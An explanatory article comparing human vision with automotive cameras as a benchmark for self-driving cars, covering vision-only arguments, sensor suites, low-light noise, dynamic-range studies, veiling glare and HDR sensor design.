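# Human vision as a benchmark for machine vision in driving: dynamic range, low-light sensitivity, resolution and field of view

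## The claim that cameras are enough, and how eyes and cameras capture light

People drive mainly by sight. Drivers also hear sirens and feel the road through the seat and steering wheel, but they rely on their eyes for lane markings, traffic lights, brake lights and pedestrians. Engineers who build self-driving cars therefore often use human vision as a benchmark, reasoning that if a person with two eyes can drive, a machine with good enough cameras might be able to as well. How well this reasoning holds depends partly on how eyes and cameras compare in the range of brightness they can handle, how much light they need, how much detail they resolve and how wide a view they have.

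Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, is the best-known advocate of the argument that cars can drive with cameras because humans drive with eyes. "Humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets," he said in October 2021. He concluded that cameras and silicon neural nets, meaning computer programs that learn from examples, are the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving", as quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk reportedly demanded cameras over radar in self-driving cars* (2021). He made the argument more briefly on an investor call in January 2025: "Obviously humans drive without shooting lasers out of their eyes" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*). He was referring to lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Musk added that the road system "was designed for passive optical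 neural nets", passive because eyes and cameras only receive light.

The 2021 claim that cameras are the only way is stronger than the claim that they are enough. Human driving is, at best, evidence that sight and a brain are enough. It cannot show that cameras are the only way. A car that drove safely everywhere with the help of lidar would disprove the 2021 claim, but cameras might still be enough. Musk gave another reason for the stronger claim in October 2021, when he said Tesla's camera software had become so good that radar data gave the system more information than it needed and made it perform worse. That argument is about how well software merges data from different sensors, so human vision is not evidence for or against it.

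Musk has also acknowledged that his comparison involves the brain as well as the eye. In an April 2021 post reproduced in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, he wrote that "a major part of real-world AI has to be solved" before cars can drive themselves, because roads suit biological neural nets with optical imagers. Even with a camera that equalled the eye in every respect, developers would still have to build the neural net. Critics dispute other steps in the argument, but the imager is the part that can be measured using physics and physiology.

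### Who uses which sensors

Tesla is the main company to have acted on the claim. From May 2021, it delivered Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. In March 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), confirmed in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* that Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras" and the software behind them. The document covers Tesla's consumer models.

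The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, follows the same approach. Tesla launched it in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), the company had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas on the eve of the launch, 45 of them Cybercabs, and its ride-hailing app sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y. *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) lists eight exterior cameras: two on the windshield, one on the front bumper, one at the rear, one in each door pillar and one on each front fender. The car also has a radar, but it is inside the cabin and is mainly used to gauge the passenger's size for the airbags. By November, Tesla was inviting selected private customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, plus $3,600 a year for the autonomous features (Cabral, 2026, *Tesla invites select customers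 to order their own driverless Cybercab*).

Waymo, the robotaxi company that Google's parent Alphabet owns, combines cameras with lidar and radar. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). The company began driverless operation with that generation in 2026. The cameras use a 17-megapixel sensor, and Waymo (2026) says this resolution let it use less than half as many cameras as in the previous generation. Lidar and radar are meant to compensate when rain, dirt or ice limits a camera's view.

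Most of the industry has sided with Waymo. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* said Tesla's strategy was at odds with most other self-driving projects. It reported that Waymo and General Motors' Cruise combined all three kinds of sensor and drove only on streets they had mapped in advance. General Motors has since given up Cruise's robotaxis, but Mathews found in 2025 that many of Tesla's rivals still relied on lidar and detailed maps.

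Waymo also compares its cameras with human vision, describing them as going "far beyond the capabilities of human sight", though it gave no measurements with that claim. It still fits lidar and radar, so the two companies draw different conclusions from the comparison.

### Light through an eye

Light enters the eye through the cornea, the clear curved surface at the front, which does about two-thirds of the focusing. It then passes through the pupil, the opening in the coloured iris. The iris narrows the pupil to about 2 millimetres across in bright light and widens it in darkness to 7 or 8 millimetres in a young adult, and rather less in an older one. Because the light admitted depends on the pupil's area, the full change in width alters it by a factor of about 12 to 16. Outdoor light varies far more than that, and most of the eye's adjustment to brightness happens further back. The lens,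 behind the pupil, does the rest of the focusing, and small muscles change its shape for near or distant objects.

The image falls on the retina, a sheet of nerve tissue about a quarter of a millimetre thick that lines the back of the eye. Its light receptors lie on the far side of the sheet, so over most of the retina the light has to cross the other cell layers to reach them. There are two kinds of receptor:

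- Rods, of which each eye has roughly 90 million, work in dim light and carry no colour information.
- Cones, about 5 million, work in brighter light. They come in three types, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum, and the brain infers colour by comparing them.

Both rods and cones work at dusk and under headlamps. Cones are densest in the fovea, a small patch at the center of the retina that gives sharp vision. The retinal layers that lie over the cones are pushed aside there.

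A photon, the smallest unit of light, changes the shape of a single pigment molecule in a receptor. This sets off a chain of chemical reactions that closes channels in the cell's outer membrane. Less current then flows into the cell, and it releases less of its chemical messenger. Bipolar cells pass the change on to ganglion cells, while horizontal and amacrine cells connect neighbouring cells sideways. The fibres of the ganglion cells, about a million of them, leave the eye as the optic nerve and carry the signal as brief electrical impulses to a relay in the middle of the brain, and from there to the visual cortex. Because the eye has some 95 million receptors, the nerve cannot send a separate reading for each one, and the retinal circuits do a good deal of processing before the signal leaves the eye.

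### Light through an automotive camera

Light enters an automotive camera through a stack of small lenses. The focus is usually fixed at a distance that keeps most of the road sharp. The aperture is usually fixed too, so it cannot widen or narrow as a pupil does. The camera instead adjusts to brighter or darker scenes by changing the exposure time and the amplification of the signal.

The image sensor sits behind the lens. It is a silicon chip covered by a grid of pixels. A pixel on its own cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers print a mosaic of colour filters over the grid, one per pixel. The usual pattern is red, green and blue. Many automotive sensors use clear or yellow filters instead of green ones, which lets in more light but makes colours somewhat less accurate.

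Each photon that a pixel's silicon absorbs frees an electron, and the pixel stores the electrons it collects during the exposure. Once the pixel is full, extra light adds nothing, so all brighter parts of the scene come out the same white. At the end of the exposure, in a step called readout, transistors turn the stored charge into a voltage and a converter turns the voltage into a number, generally one row of pixels at a time. To capture a wider range of brightness, car sensors commonly merge several readings of each scene, taken with different exposure times or amplification.

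The numbers then go to an image processor, which works out the two colours that each pixel did not record, smooths random speckle and compresses the range of brightness into fewer bits. Some of this processing helps human viewers more than computers, and a developer can skip part of it. NHTSA notes that Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025, which the company said eliminates the loss of performance under glare. The phrase most plausibly describes a neural network that receives pixel values before the image processor changes them, since ordinary pixels store charge and do not count individual photons.

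The neural network is the last stage. At Tesla's AI Day in 2021, the company's presenter explained that its network turns the images from eight cameras into what Tesla calls the vector space, according to pharath's transcript, *Tesla AI day 2021*. The vector space is a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings, with the positions of lines, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and the position, orientation and speed of other cars. The presenter showed a slide of the wiring of an animal's visual cortex alongside the network and said the car could be thought of as an animal. Each camera outputs only a grid of brightness values, from which the network infers depth and speed.

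### Luminance, and three scales for a ratio

The light an eye or a camera receives from a patch of road depends on the patch's luminance, which is the light the surface sends towards the viewer, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). In clear air, luminance does not fall with distance. A patch of asphalt twice as far away sends a quarter as much light into the pupil, but it also covers a quarter of the area in the image, so it looks equally bright.

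Luminance is different from illuminance, the light that falls *on* a surface, in lux. For a matt surface the two are related by

luminance = reflectance × illuminance / π

Dry asphalt reflects about a tenth of the light that reaches it. In full sun, at 100,000 lux, its luminance is 0.1 × 100,000 / 3.14, or about 3,000 cd/m². The other asphalt values below come from the same calculation, except the one for the street-lit road, which is a typical figure from lighting practice. The headlamp value assumes a beam of 30,000 candelas from a lamp face of 100 square centimetres.

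| What the viewer looks at | Approximate luminance (cd/m²) |
|---|---|
| Asphalt under starlight, no moon | 0.00003 |
| Asphalt under a full moon | 0.006 |
| Asphalt under street lamps | 1 |
| Asphalt on an overcast day | 300 |
| Asphalt in full sun | 3,000 |
| White paint in full sun | 25,000 |
| High-beam headlamp, seen head-on | 3,000,000 |
| The sun's disc, high in the sky | 1,600,000,000 |

The candela weights each wavelength by the eye's sensitivity in daylight, so infrared light, which the eye cannot see, adds nothing to measured luminance. Silicon does respond to near infrared. Unless a filter blocks it, two surfaces of equal luminance can produce different signals in a camera.

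The values in the table span a factor of about 50 trillion, and ratios that large are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. Vision scientists use log units, each a factor of 10, and photographers use stops, each a factor of 2. Sensor makers use decibels (dB), calculated as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio.

| Ratio of light levels | Log units | Stops | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 6 |
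| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.6 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 13.3 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 19.9 | 120 |
| 100,000,000 | 8 | 26.6 | 160 |

Decibels cause mistakes because they are calculated in two ways. In acoustics and radio, engineers multiply the logarithm of a power ratio by 10, so 120 dB means a trillion to one. A pixel's output is a voltage, so sensor makers multiply by 20, as is customary for voltages. A camera's dynamic range of 120 dB is therefore a million to one.

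For example, an oncoming high beam is about 500 million times brighter than the moonlit verge next to it, a ratio of 8.7 log units, 29 stops or 174 dB.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and photon noise

An eye or a camera can make out a dim object only if it catches enough light and the resulting signal stands out from random fluctuation. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the signal divided by its fluctuation, measures how clearly the signal stands out.

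Some of the fluctuation is in the light itself. Photons arrive independently and at random, so even a steady lamp delivers a slightly different number in each interval. This variation is called photon noise, and its typical size is the square root of the average count. A pixel that catches 100 photons on average will fluctuate by about 10, and about two-thirds of its readings will fall between 90 and 110. Its SNR is 100/10, or 10. With an average of 10,000 photons, the fluctuation is 100 and the SNR is also 100. Because the SNR grows with the square root of the photon count, doubling it takes four times as much light.

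Suppose that those 100 photons come from a patch of dark road, and that a pedestrian's coat beside it reflects 10 per cent more light and yields 110. The difference of 10 photons is smaller than the combined fluctuation of the two readings, which is √(100 + 110), or about 14.5, so the coat will often appear darker than the road in a single pair of readings. With a hundred times as much light, the contrast is still 10 per cent, but the difference is 1,000 photons against a combined fluctuation of about 145, which is hard to miss.

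The number of photons in a reading is proportional to the luminance of the patch, its apparent size, the area of the pupil or lens opening, and how long the detector collects light. It also depends on quantum efficiency, the share of arriving photons that the detector turns into a usable signal. If 100 photons arrive and the detector uses half of them, the signal-to-noise ratio is √50, or about 7.

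Detectors add noise of their own. In a camera, readout contributes a small random error to every pixel, which engineers express as a number of electrons. If a pixel has collected S electrons and the readout error is r, then

SNR = S / √(S + r²)

An error of 5 electrons slightly lowers the SNR of a pixel holding 100 electrons, from 10 to 8.9. For a pixel holding only 4 electrons, the SNR drops from 2 to about 0.7, so the signal is smaller than the noise. Rods have a different source of error. Heat alone occasionally flips a pigment molecule, which produces the same signal as a photon would.

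## Three things a human benchmark can mean

Someone who holds up human sight as a benchmark for cameras may be making any of three claims:

- Human driving is an existence proof. People drive by the light that reaches their eyes, so driving by sight is possible.
- Human sight is a floor. A machine should see at least as well as a person before it drives.
- Human sight is a target. A machine that sees as well as a person sees well enough to drive.

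The existence proof is about whether a method can work, and it sets no standard for any particular camera. Treating human vision as a floor means that a camera must see at least as well as a person, while treating it as a target means that seeing that well is enough. A camera can satisfy one of these claims and fail another.

In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with video cameras and software that let them keep their lane and overtake at up to 130 km/h. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts that his team then planned a 1,600-kilometre trip on open roads, with the system driving 95 per cent of the time. The cars had no range-finding sensors, so they supported the existence proof, at least on motorways. But their cameras were below the floor on colour. They worked in black and white and could not pick out the yellow lines that road crews paint over white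 ones in construction zones, which a driver with normal colour vision does easily.

A camera can also reach the floor and still not be good enough. Suppose it detects pedestrians after dark at the same distance as an attentive driver. Drivers are bad at seeing pedestrians in the dark. More than three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to the study summarised in PeopleForBikes' *New Study Highlights Recent Decline in Pedestrian Deaths*. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, projected 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025 in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026). Alcohol and fatigue also contribute to night-time crashes, but a camera that only matched human vision would not prevent the deaths that happen because the driver saw the pedestrian too late.

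By contrast, a shuttle driving at 25 km/h around a dry, well-lit campus can stop within a few metres, so a camera much less sharp than human vision may be enough.

Musk's argument from human driving is an existence proof. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, applied it in 2021 to judging depth and speed. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the main argument against relying on cameras was that neural networks might not be able to judge distance without help from lidar.

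### Comparing eyes with sensors, or drivers with drivers

Engineers can compare an eye with a camera, or a human driver with a machine driver. Comparing drivers involves judgement, reaction time and caution as well as sight, and a machine can make up for weakness in one with strength in another.

Regulators have based their minimum standard on the driver's overall performance. Rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 require an automated system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, called the approach "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A 2021 UN regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane. *Scenario-based assessment of automated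 driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation's method for deciding which collisions such a system should prevent relies on a simulation of "a skilled and attentive human driver".

Waymo developed its own simulated driver, the Reference Driver, with the Dutch university TU Delft to judge how well its cars avoid crashes (Waymo, 2026). The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, reproduces how people respond when a car ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into their lane, or another driver fails to yield at an intersection. The model does not set a standard for eyesight.

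A human benchmark also depends on which human is chosen. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts a hypothetical driver who is always attentive with the "careful and competent" driver preferred by Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety. The article applies both standards to a robotaxi crash in Santa Monica, on a street full of double-parked cars and children at school drop-off time. The first standard concerns how quickly the robotaxi braked, while Koopman would ask whether it should already have slowed down before any child ran into the road. A careful driver slows there because they know how children tend to behave, which they could not learn from sharper eyesight alone.

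Human and automated drivers can also be compared by their safety records. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, based on data through June 2026. Its cars carry lidar and radar, so the result does not show whether cameras alone would be enough. Not everyone accepts that being safer than the average driver is sufficient. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point.

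### Scoring a sensor by its weakest parameter

Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, compared components, scoring 24 image sensors against the eye on eight parameters: power consumption, visual field, spatial resolution, temporal resolution (how well the device follows rapid change) and four properties related to signal and noise. Those four include dynamic range and the dark limit, which is the faintest light the device can detect.

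For the eye, Skorka and Joseph drew on experiments with living observers and with cadavers. Living observers report what they see, so their measurements reflect the retina and brain as well as the optics. For the cameras, Skorka and Joseph assumed an ideal lens in front of each sensor. This overstates the cameras' performance, because a real lens loses some light and scatters some of the rest across the image as veiling glare.

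Each sensor's overall score was its worst shortfall relative to the eye. The scores ran from 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, so the best sensor was about 40 times worse than the eye on its weakest parameter and the worst was about 30,000 times worse. The sensors fell furthest short in dynamic range and the dark limit.

Scoring by the weakest parameter ranks a camera that is ten times worse than the eye on all eight parameters above one that equals the eye on seven and is 100 times worse on the eighth. The rule makes sense for an engineer who wants to rival the eye in every respect and needs to know what to fix next. It is less useful for driving, where some parameters hardly matter. A car, for instance, can easily supply a camera that uses far more power than a retina.

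None of the 24 sensors met a minimum standard covering all eight parameters, but the scores don't show whether any of them provided good enough vision for driving.

Skorka and Joseph suggested that the gap might exist because the retina has several layers of cells, while most image sensors of the time had all their circuitry in a single plane. They recommended stacking circuitry in layers.

### Rating sensors for the road

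In *Sensor Fusion* (2017), Schoettle of the University of Michigan started from the tasks of driving and rated human drivers and three kinds of sensor as follows.

| Performance aspect | Human | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Object classification | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Distance estimation | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Edge detection | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
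| Lane tracking | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Visibility range | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Poor weather | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Darkness or low light | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |

Schoettle rated the camera above the human in only one row, darkness. He also rated short-range radio links between vehicles. A car that combined all the sensors with such a link scored "Good" in every row, and he concluded that matching human sensing would take a variety of sensors.

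The ratings are rough. Schoettle adapted those for the sensors partly from an investment bank's report, and he did not define "good", "fair" and "poor" with measurements. He rated lidar poor at lane tracking but listed its view of lane markings as a strength elsewhere in the report. *All You Need for Object Detection*, a 2025 survey, rates cameras poor at night, which is lower than Schoettle's 2017 rating. Cameras did not get worse in between, so the raters must have meant different things by the words.

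His estimates of distance are more useful. He estimated that a driver can see a pedestrian or an object in the road from 1,000 metres or more by day, and from 75 metres at night under typical US low beams. He put the eye's resolution at about 0.02 degrees, which is close to 20/20 vision and sharper than most US states require for a driving licence. He estimated that the two eyes share a field of view of about 120 degrees.

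Schoettle estimated a range of about 150 metres for a single camera, 100 metres or less for a stereo pair, 200 for lidar and 250 for radar. The camera's 150 metres cannot fairly be compared with the human eye's 75 metres at night, because the camera figure is a general working range and the human figure is for a driver looking at something lit only by headlamps. Schoettle said that darkness shortens a camera's range but gave no separate night figure.

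### How fast a driver can go on 75 metres of sight

A driver who wants to be able to stop for anything in the road has to stop within the distance he or she can see. Schoettle calculated the stopping distance as the distance covered before the brakes go on plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × μ × g)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². He took μ as 0.8 on a dry road and gave the human driver a fairly quick reaction time of 1.6 seconds. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, the car travels 35.6 metres before braking and 31.5 metres while braking, a total of 67 metres. At 85 km/h the total is 73 metres, just under the 75 metres the driver can see. At 90 km/h it is 80 metres, so the car cannot stop before reaching a pedestrian who first comes into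 view at 75 metres.

For a wet road, he halved the friction and lengthened the human driver's reaction time to 2.5 seconds. The automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds on a dry road and 0.75 seconds on a wet one.

| Who or what is looking | Range | Top speed, dry | Top speed, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at night, low beams | 75 m | 85 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Automated car with radar | 250 m | 210 km/h | 145 km/h |
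| Driver by day | 1,000 m | 405 km/h | 285 km/h |

The speeds are rounded, and the wet-road figure for the driver at night is slightly high, since stopping from 60 km/h takes 77 metres. Many people drive faster than 85 km/h at night on low beams. They usually avoid a crash because the road ahead is nearly always clear, or whatever is on it has its own lights.

The same equation shows why comparing eyesight alone can mislead about driving performance. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a machine can stop from 85 km/h in 47 metres. It could detect the pedestrian 26 metres later than the human driver and still stop in the same place. If it detected the pedestrian at the full 75 metres, it could travel at 110 km/h and still stop in time. By day, a camera with a range of 150 metres sees less than a sixth as far as Schoettle's driver, but a machine can stop from 160 km/h within that range.

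Schoettle found a similar trade-off when another car approaches from the side and both are travelling at 65 km/h. The human driver can see the other car at least 7 seconds before they would collide. The automated car's lidar detects it with just under 6 seconds left, and its camera with around 5 seconds left, if at all. Because the automated car needs less time to stop, both end up with roughly 4 seconds to spare.

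Schoettle's comparison rests on favourable assumptions. The human driver is alert, rested and experienced, with 20/20 sight, and both driver and machine always make the right decision. Schoettle had no published data on how fast automated cars react, so he took his figures from conversations with people who knew the systems. He also calculated what the human and the machine can do, not how often they would do it. The automated car's half-second reaction time, for example, assumes that its software has recognised the pedestrian.

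### Why the two comparisons disagree about darkness

Skorka and Joseph found that the dark limit was one of the two main factors keeping cameras from equalling the eye. Schoettle, who was measuring something different, rated the eye poor in the dark and the camera fair.

The dark limit concerns the faintest light that can be detected, and a dark-adapted eye is extremely good at detecting faint light. Drivers seldom need this ability, because asphalt under street lamps is some 30,000 times brighter than asphalt under starlight, and on unlit roads drivers use headlamps. How well they can see a pedestrian then depends on how much light the lamps throw on the pedestrian, how far the clothing stands out from the background and how much glare comes from other cars. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they put little light on anything far ahead. Schoettle's figure of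 75 metres is for an eye working with those lamps. On a moonless path with no lamps, the same eye might do far better than a camera.

Schoettle's question is more relevant to a car, though his answer is only a coarse rating. Skorka and Joseph's question is better defined, but a camera could close much of the gap they measured without detecting a pedestrian any sooner, if it improved only at light levels below those on a headlamp-lit road.

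Both comparisons are now partly out of date. Manufacturers now sell stacked sensors of the kind Skorka and Joseph recommended, and current automotive sensors cover a far wider range of brightness than most of those available in 2011. Schoettle's estimates of camera range predate Waymo's 17-megapixel cameras. In 2022, US regulators allowed adaptive headlamps, which keep the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle other drivers, so 75 metres is too short for cars that have them. Schoettle also counted on radio links to extend what a car can detect, but in 2020 the US communications regulator decided to phase them out in favour of a cellular technology. His figures for tyre friction and human reaction time still hold, and so does the 85 km/h limit for a driver on ordinary low beams.

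## Dynamic range: one scene at a time, and after adjustment

Sources give two very different figures for the dynamic range of the human eye. The larger is the adaptive range, the full span of light levels in which the eye can work given time to adjust. *Preliminary Result on the Direct Assessment of Perceptible Simultaneous Luminance Dynamic Range* (Jiang and Fairchild, 2021) cites values of up to 14 log units, or a hundred trillion to one. The smaller is the simultaneous dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of one scene in which a person can make out detail at the same moment. It is between 3 and 4 log units. *The Perceptual Quantizer* (Kunkel, 2022) shows both, with an adaptive range from about 0.000001 to 100,000,000 cd/m² and a simultaneous range of about 3.6 log units that shifts up and down within it.

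Whether the eye or the camera has the wider dynamic range depends on which figure is used for the eye. Manufacturers rate many automotive image sensors at 120 dB, or 6 log units. That is smaller than the eye's range with adjustment (14 log units, or 280 dB) by a factor of 100 million, but larger than its range within one scene (3.7 log units, or 74 dB) by a factor of 200. The sensor's rating describes a single image, so the fair comparison is with the eye's range within one scene.

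The adaptive range still matters to a driver, who may go from a sunlit street into an underground car park. But driving doesn't require all 14 log units. The range from moonlit asphalt to an oncoming high beam is 8.7 log units, and drivers don't need to see detail inside the lamp.

### What people can see at once

Kunkel and Reinhard (2010), in *A reassessment of the simultaneous dynamic range of the human visual system*, tried to resolve why published estimates ranged from 2 to 4 log units. They let viewers adapt fully to a background of fixed brightness on a high-dynamic-range display, then showed them a faint pattern of soft-edged stripes. They measured how bright and how dark the pattern could get before viewers stopped seeing the stripes. The two limits were 3.7 log units apart under specific viewing conditions, but the result changed with how long the pattern stayed on screen, how strong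 its stripes were and how bright the background was. That may be why Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Perceptual Impact of Peak Luminance and Contrast in Direct View HDR Display*, cite the same work for a range of more than 4.7 log units.

*HDR in Consideration of the Abilities of the Human Visual System*, by Lenzen, Hedtke and Christmann, points out a weakness in Kunkel and Reinhard's design. Kunkel and Reinhard measured the bright limit and the dark limit one after the other. In a real scene, highlights and shadows appear at the same time, and light from the highlights scatters inside the eye and obscures the shadows.

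Jiang and Fairchild showed viewers the bright and dark areas at the same time. They found a maximum dynamic range of about 3.3 log units, or 66 dB, which depended on the size and luminance of the bright area and on how fine the pattern was. Their result is the better guide to a road scene, though the two studies differ by only a factor of 2.5.

Lenzen and colleagues tested 41 people. They put dark grey patches in the middle of a large television screen, with a bright bar on each side, and asked people to read black letters on the patches within a few seconds. In a dim room, the bars were 616 to 8,561 times as bright as the darkest readable patch (56 to 79 dB), depending on the bars' size, brightness and position. Brighter bars hid more of the dark patches but still widened the dynamic range, because the brightness of the bars rose faster than that of the darkest readable patch. The bars reached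 only 1,000 cd/m², far dimmer than a headlamp.

Outdoor scenes vary just as much. In *A Model of Local Adaptation*, Vangorp, Myszkowski and colleagues built a model of glare and adaptation from laboratory measurements and applied it to 76 wide-angle views from a collection of natural scenes. The visible range varied from 5 to 14 stops (30 to 84 dB) and was most often about 10 stops (60 dB). They concluded that no single number can describe the eye's simultaneous range.

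### Veiling glare in the eye and in the lens

Veiling glare sets much of that limit. Light from a bright source scatters in the cornea, the lens and the fluid of the eye, and some of it lands on parts of the retina where the image should be dark.

In *Glare-limited appearances in HDR images* (2009), Rizzi and McCann changed a picture's dynamic range while keeping the glare almost constant. They put a photographic transparency with 40 grey patches on a light box in a dark room, then laid an identical one on top. The white areas lost little light, so they produced nearly the same glare, but the blacks became 500 times darker and the range rose from about 500:1 to 250,000:1. Five observers rated each patch on a scale from 1 for black to 100 for white. If the eye could use the extra range, the ratings should have spread over it.

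They did so only when the patches had a black surround. When half the surround was white, observers rated patches as black at 2.3 log units below white, whether they viewed one transparency or two. This range was 2.0 log units when the surround was entirely white and 2.9 when it was 8 per cent white. It reached 5.0 with no white in the surround, but Rizzi and McCann note that this requires a completely dark room, which has little in common with ordinary scenes. A driver facing a bright sky is closer to the first three cases.

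Cameras have the same problem. Light scatters from dust and scratches on the lens and from the edge of the aperture, and bounces between the glass surfaces. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, McCann and Rizzi photographed a target with a range of 4.3 log units on film that could record 4.0. Glare inside the camera cut the range reaching the film to 3.5 log units when the target had a black surround, and to 2.4 when the surround was white. People looking at the same target could tell all 40 patches apart when the surround was black. When it was white, they couldn't tell apart patches below 2 cd/m², which left them a range of just under 3 log units.

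In this one direct comparison, the eye did slightly better than the camera, but the two figures measure different things. The camera's figure is the range of light that reached the film. The observers' figure also reflects how the visual system exaggerates differences between neighbouring areas, which partly offsets glare. The comparison also used only one film camera. Vangorp and colleagues assumed that a camera's glare is usually much lower than the eye's, but they did not measure it. A car's camera may have a cleaner optical design than either the eye or the film camera, but road dirt on the outside may add glare.

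A rough calculation shows how reflections inside even a good lens can reduce contrast at night. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, note that a modern coated lens surface reflects less than 1 per cent of the light. Stray light must reflect twice to reach the sensor, so any one pair of surfaces passes on less than a ten-thousandth of it. For a high beam at 3,000,000 cd/m², that is up to 300 cd/m². Even spread over a hundred times the lamp's area in the image, it could add up to 3 cd/m² to a road that may have a luminance of 1 cd/m² under street lamps. A lens with 12 surfaces has 66 such pairs, each of which adds stray light.

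### What a rating of 120 dB measures

Gong and Zhong, who reviewed vision sensors for driving, found that automotive sensors typically achieve a dynamic range of 120 to 140 dB, according to Higher Education Press' *Why Self-Driving Cars Still Struggle to See the Road Clearly* (2026). Norman Koren of Imatest, which makes camera-testing software, mentions ratings of up to 150 dB in *Information-based Dynamic Range*.

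These ratings overstate a camera's dynamic range because they describe the sensor chip alone. Koren writes that reflections from lens surfaces keep the practical range of a complete camera under 100 dB, however high the sensor's own range is. IEEE 2020, the automotive image-quality standard, therefore treats flare and dynamic range as separate measurements.

The rating is also generous at the dark end. By convention, the lower limit is the level at which the signal equals the sensor's own noise, where an object is barely distinguishable from random speckle. Suppose a sensor has a readout error of 2 electrons and a rating of 120 dB. Its brightest measurable light corresponds to 2 million electrons. The sensor never stores most of them, because it captures bright areas with a shorter exposure. To reach an SNR of 4, a pixel in the dark part of the image needs about 19 electrons instead of 2,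 which reduces the range to 100 dB. An SNR of 10 requires 104 electrons and reduces the range to 86 dB.

Vangorp and colleagues required an SNR of at least 4 when they calculated the visible range of natural scenes, so their figure of 60 dB for the eye can be compared with 100 dB for this sensor.

| What is measured | Log units | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, after adjustment | up to 14 | up to 280 |
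| Eye, at once, limits measured in turn (Kunkel and Reinhard) | 3.7 | 74 |
| Eye, at once, measured directly (Jiang and Fairchild) | 3.3 | 66 |
| Eye, at once, commonest value in natural scenes (Vangorp and colleagues) | 3.0 | 60 |
| Eye, at once, white surround (Rizzi and McCann) | 2.0 | 40 |
| Automotive sensor without a lens | 6 to 7 | 120 to 140 |
| Camera with a lens (Koren) | under 5 | under 100 |

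Even after these deductions, a good automotive camera probably captures at least as much dynamic range in a single image as a driver sees at one moment. But its advantage over the eye is far smaller than the ratings imply, and a large, bright light source could eliminate it.

### How sensors extend their range

A single exposure of a small pixel covers perhaps 60 to 75 dB. Designers reach 120 dB by combining several readings of the scene.

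The older method takes three or four exposures of different lengths in quick succession. The longest exposure records the dark areas, and the shorter ones record areas too bright for it. Anything that moves between exposures appears in a different place in each. A car crossing the road at 15 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, so its edges can be doubled or smeared where the exposures join.

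Split pixels avoid this by recording bright and dark areas during the same exposure. Each pixel contains a large light detector and a small one. In the OmniVision design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small detector is 100 times less sensitive. The sensor reads the large detector twice, with high and low amplification, and the small one once. Software uses the large detector's readings and switches to the small detector's where the large one has overflowed.

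Every method of this kind loses signal quality at the join between exposures. If a pixel is full at 10,000 electrons, a patch of road that just fills it has an SNR of 100, the square root of the count. A slightly brighter patch overflows the pixel, so the camera has to use the next exposure. If that exposure is 16 times shorter, the pixel collects 625 electrons and the SNR drops to 25. Random fluctuation rises from 1 per cent of the signal to 4 per cent, so a faint mark that is visible on the darker patch can disappear on the brighter one. The SNR climbs again for still brighter patches and returns to 100 at 16 times the original brightness.

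A bigger step between readings extends the range further but makes the drop in SNR larger. A ratio of 16 adds 24 dB of range. A ratio of 100 adds 40 dB, but the count falls from 10,000 electrons to 100 and the SNR from 100 to 10. Software can average neighbouring pixels to reduce the noise, but this loses fine detail.

### LED flicker and motion blur

Traffic lights, road signs and car lamps increasingly use LEDs, many of which switch on and off too fast for people to notice. A camera with a short exposure can capture a lamp while it is off. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, says this happens mostly by day, when the camera uses short exposures to keep moving objects sharp.

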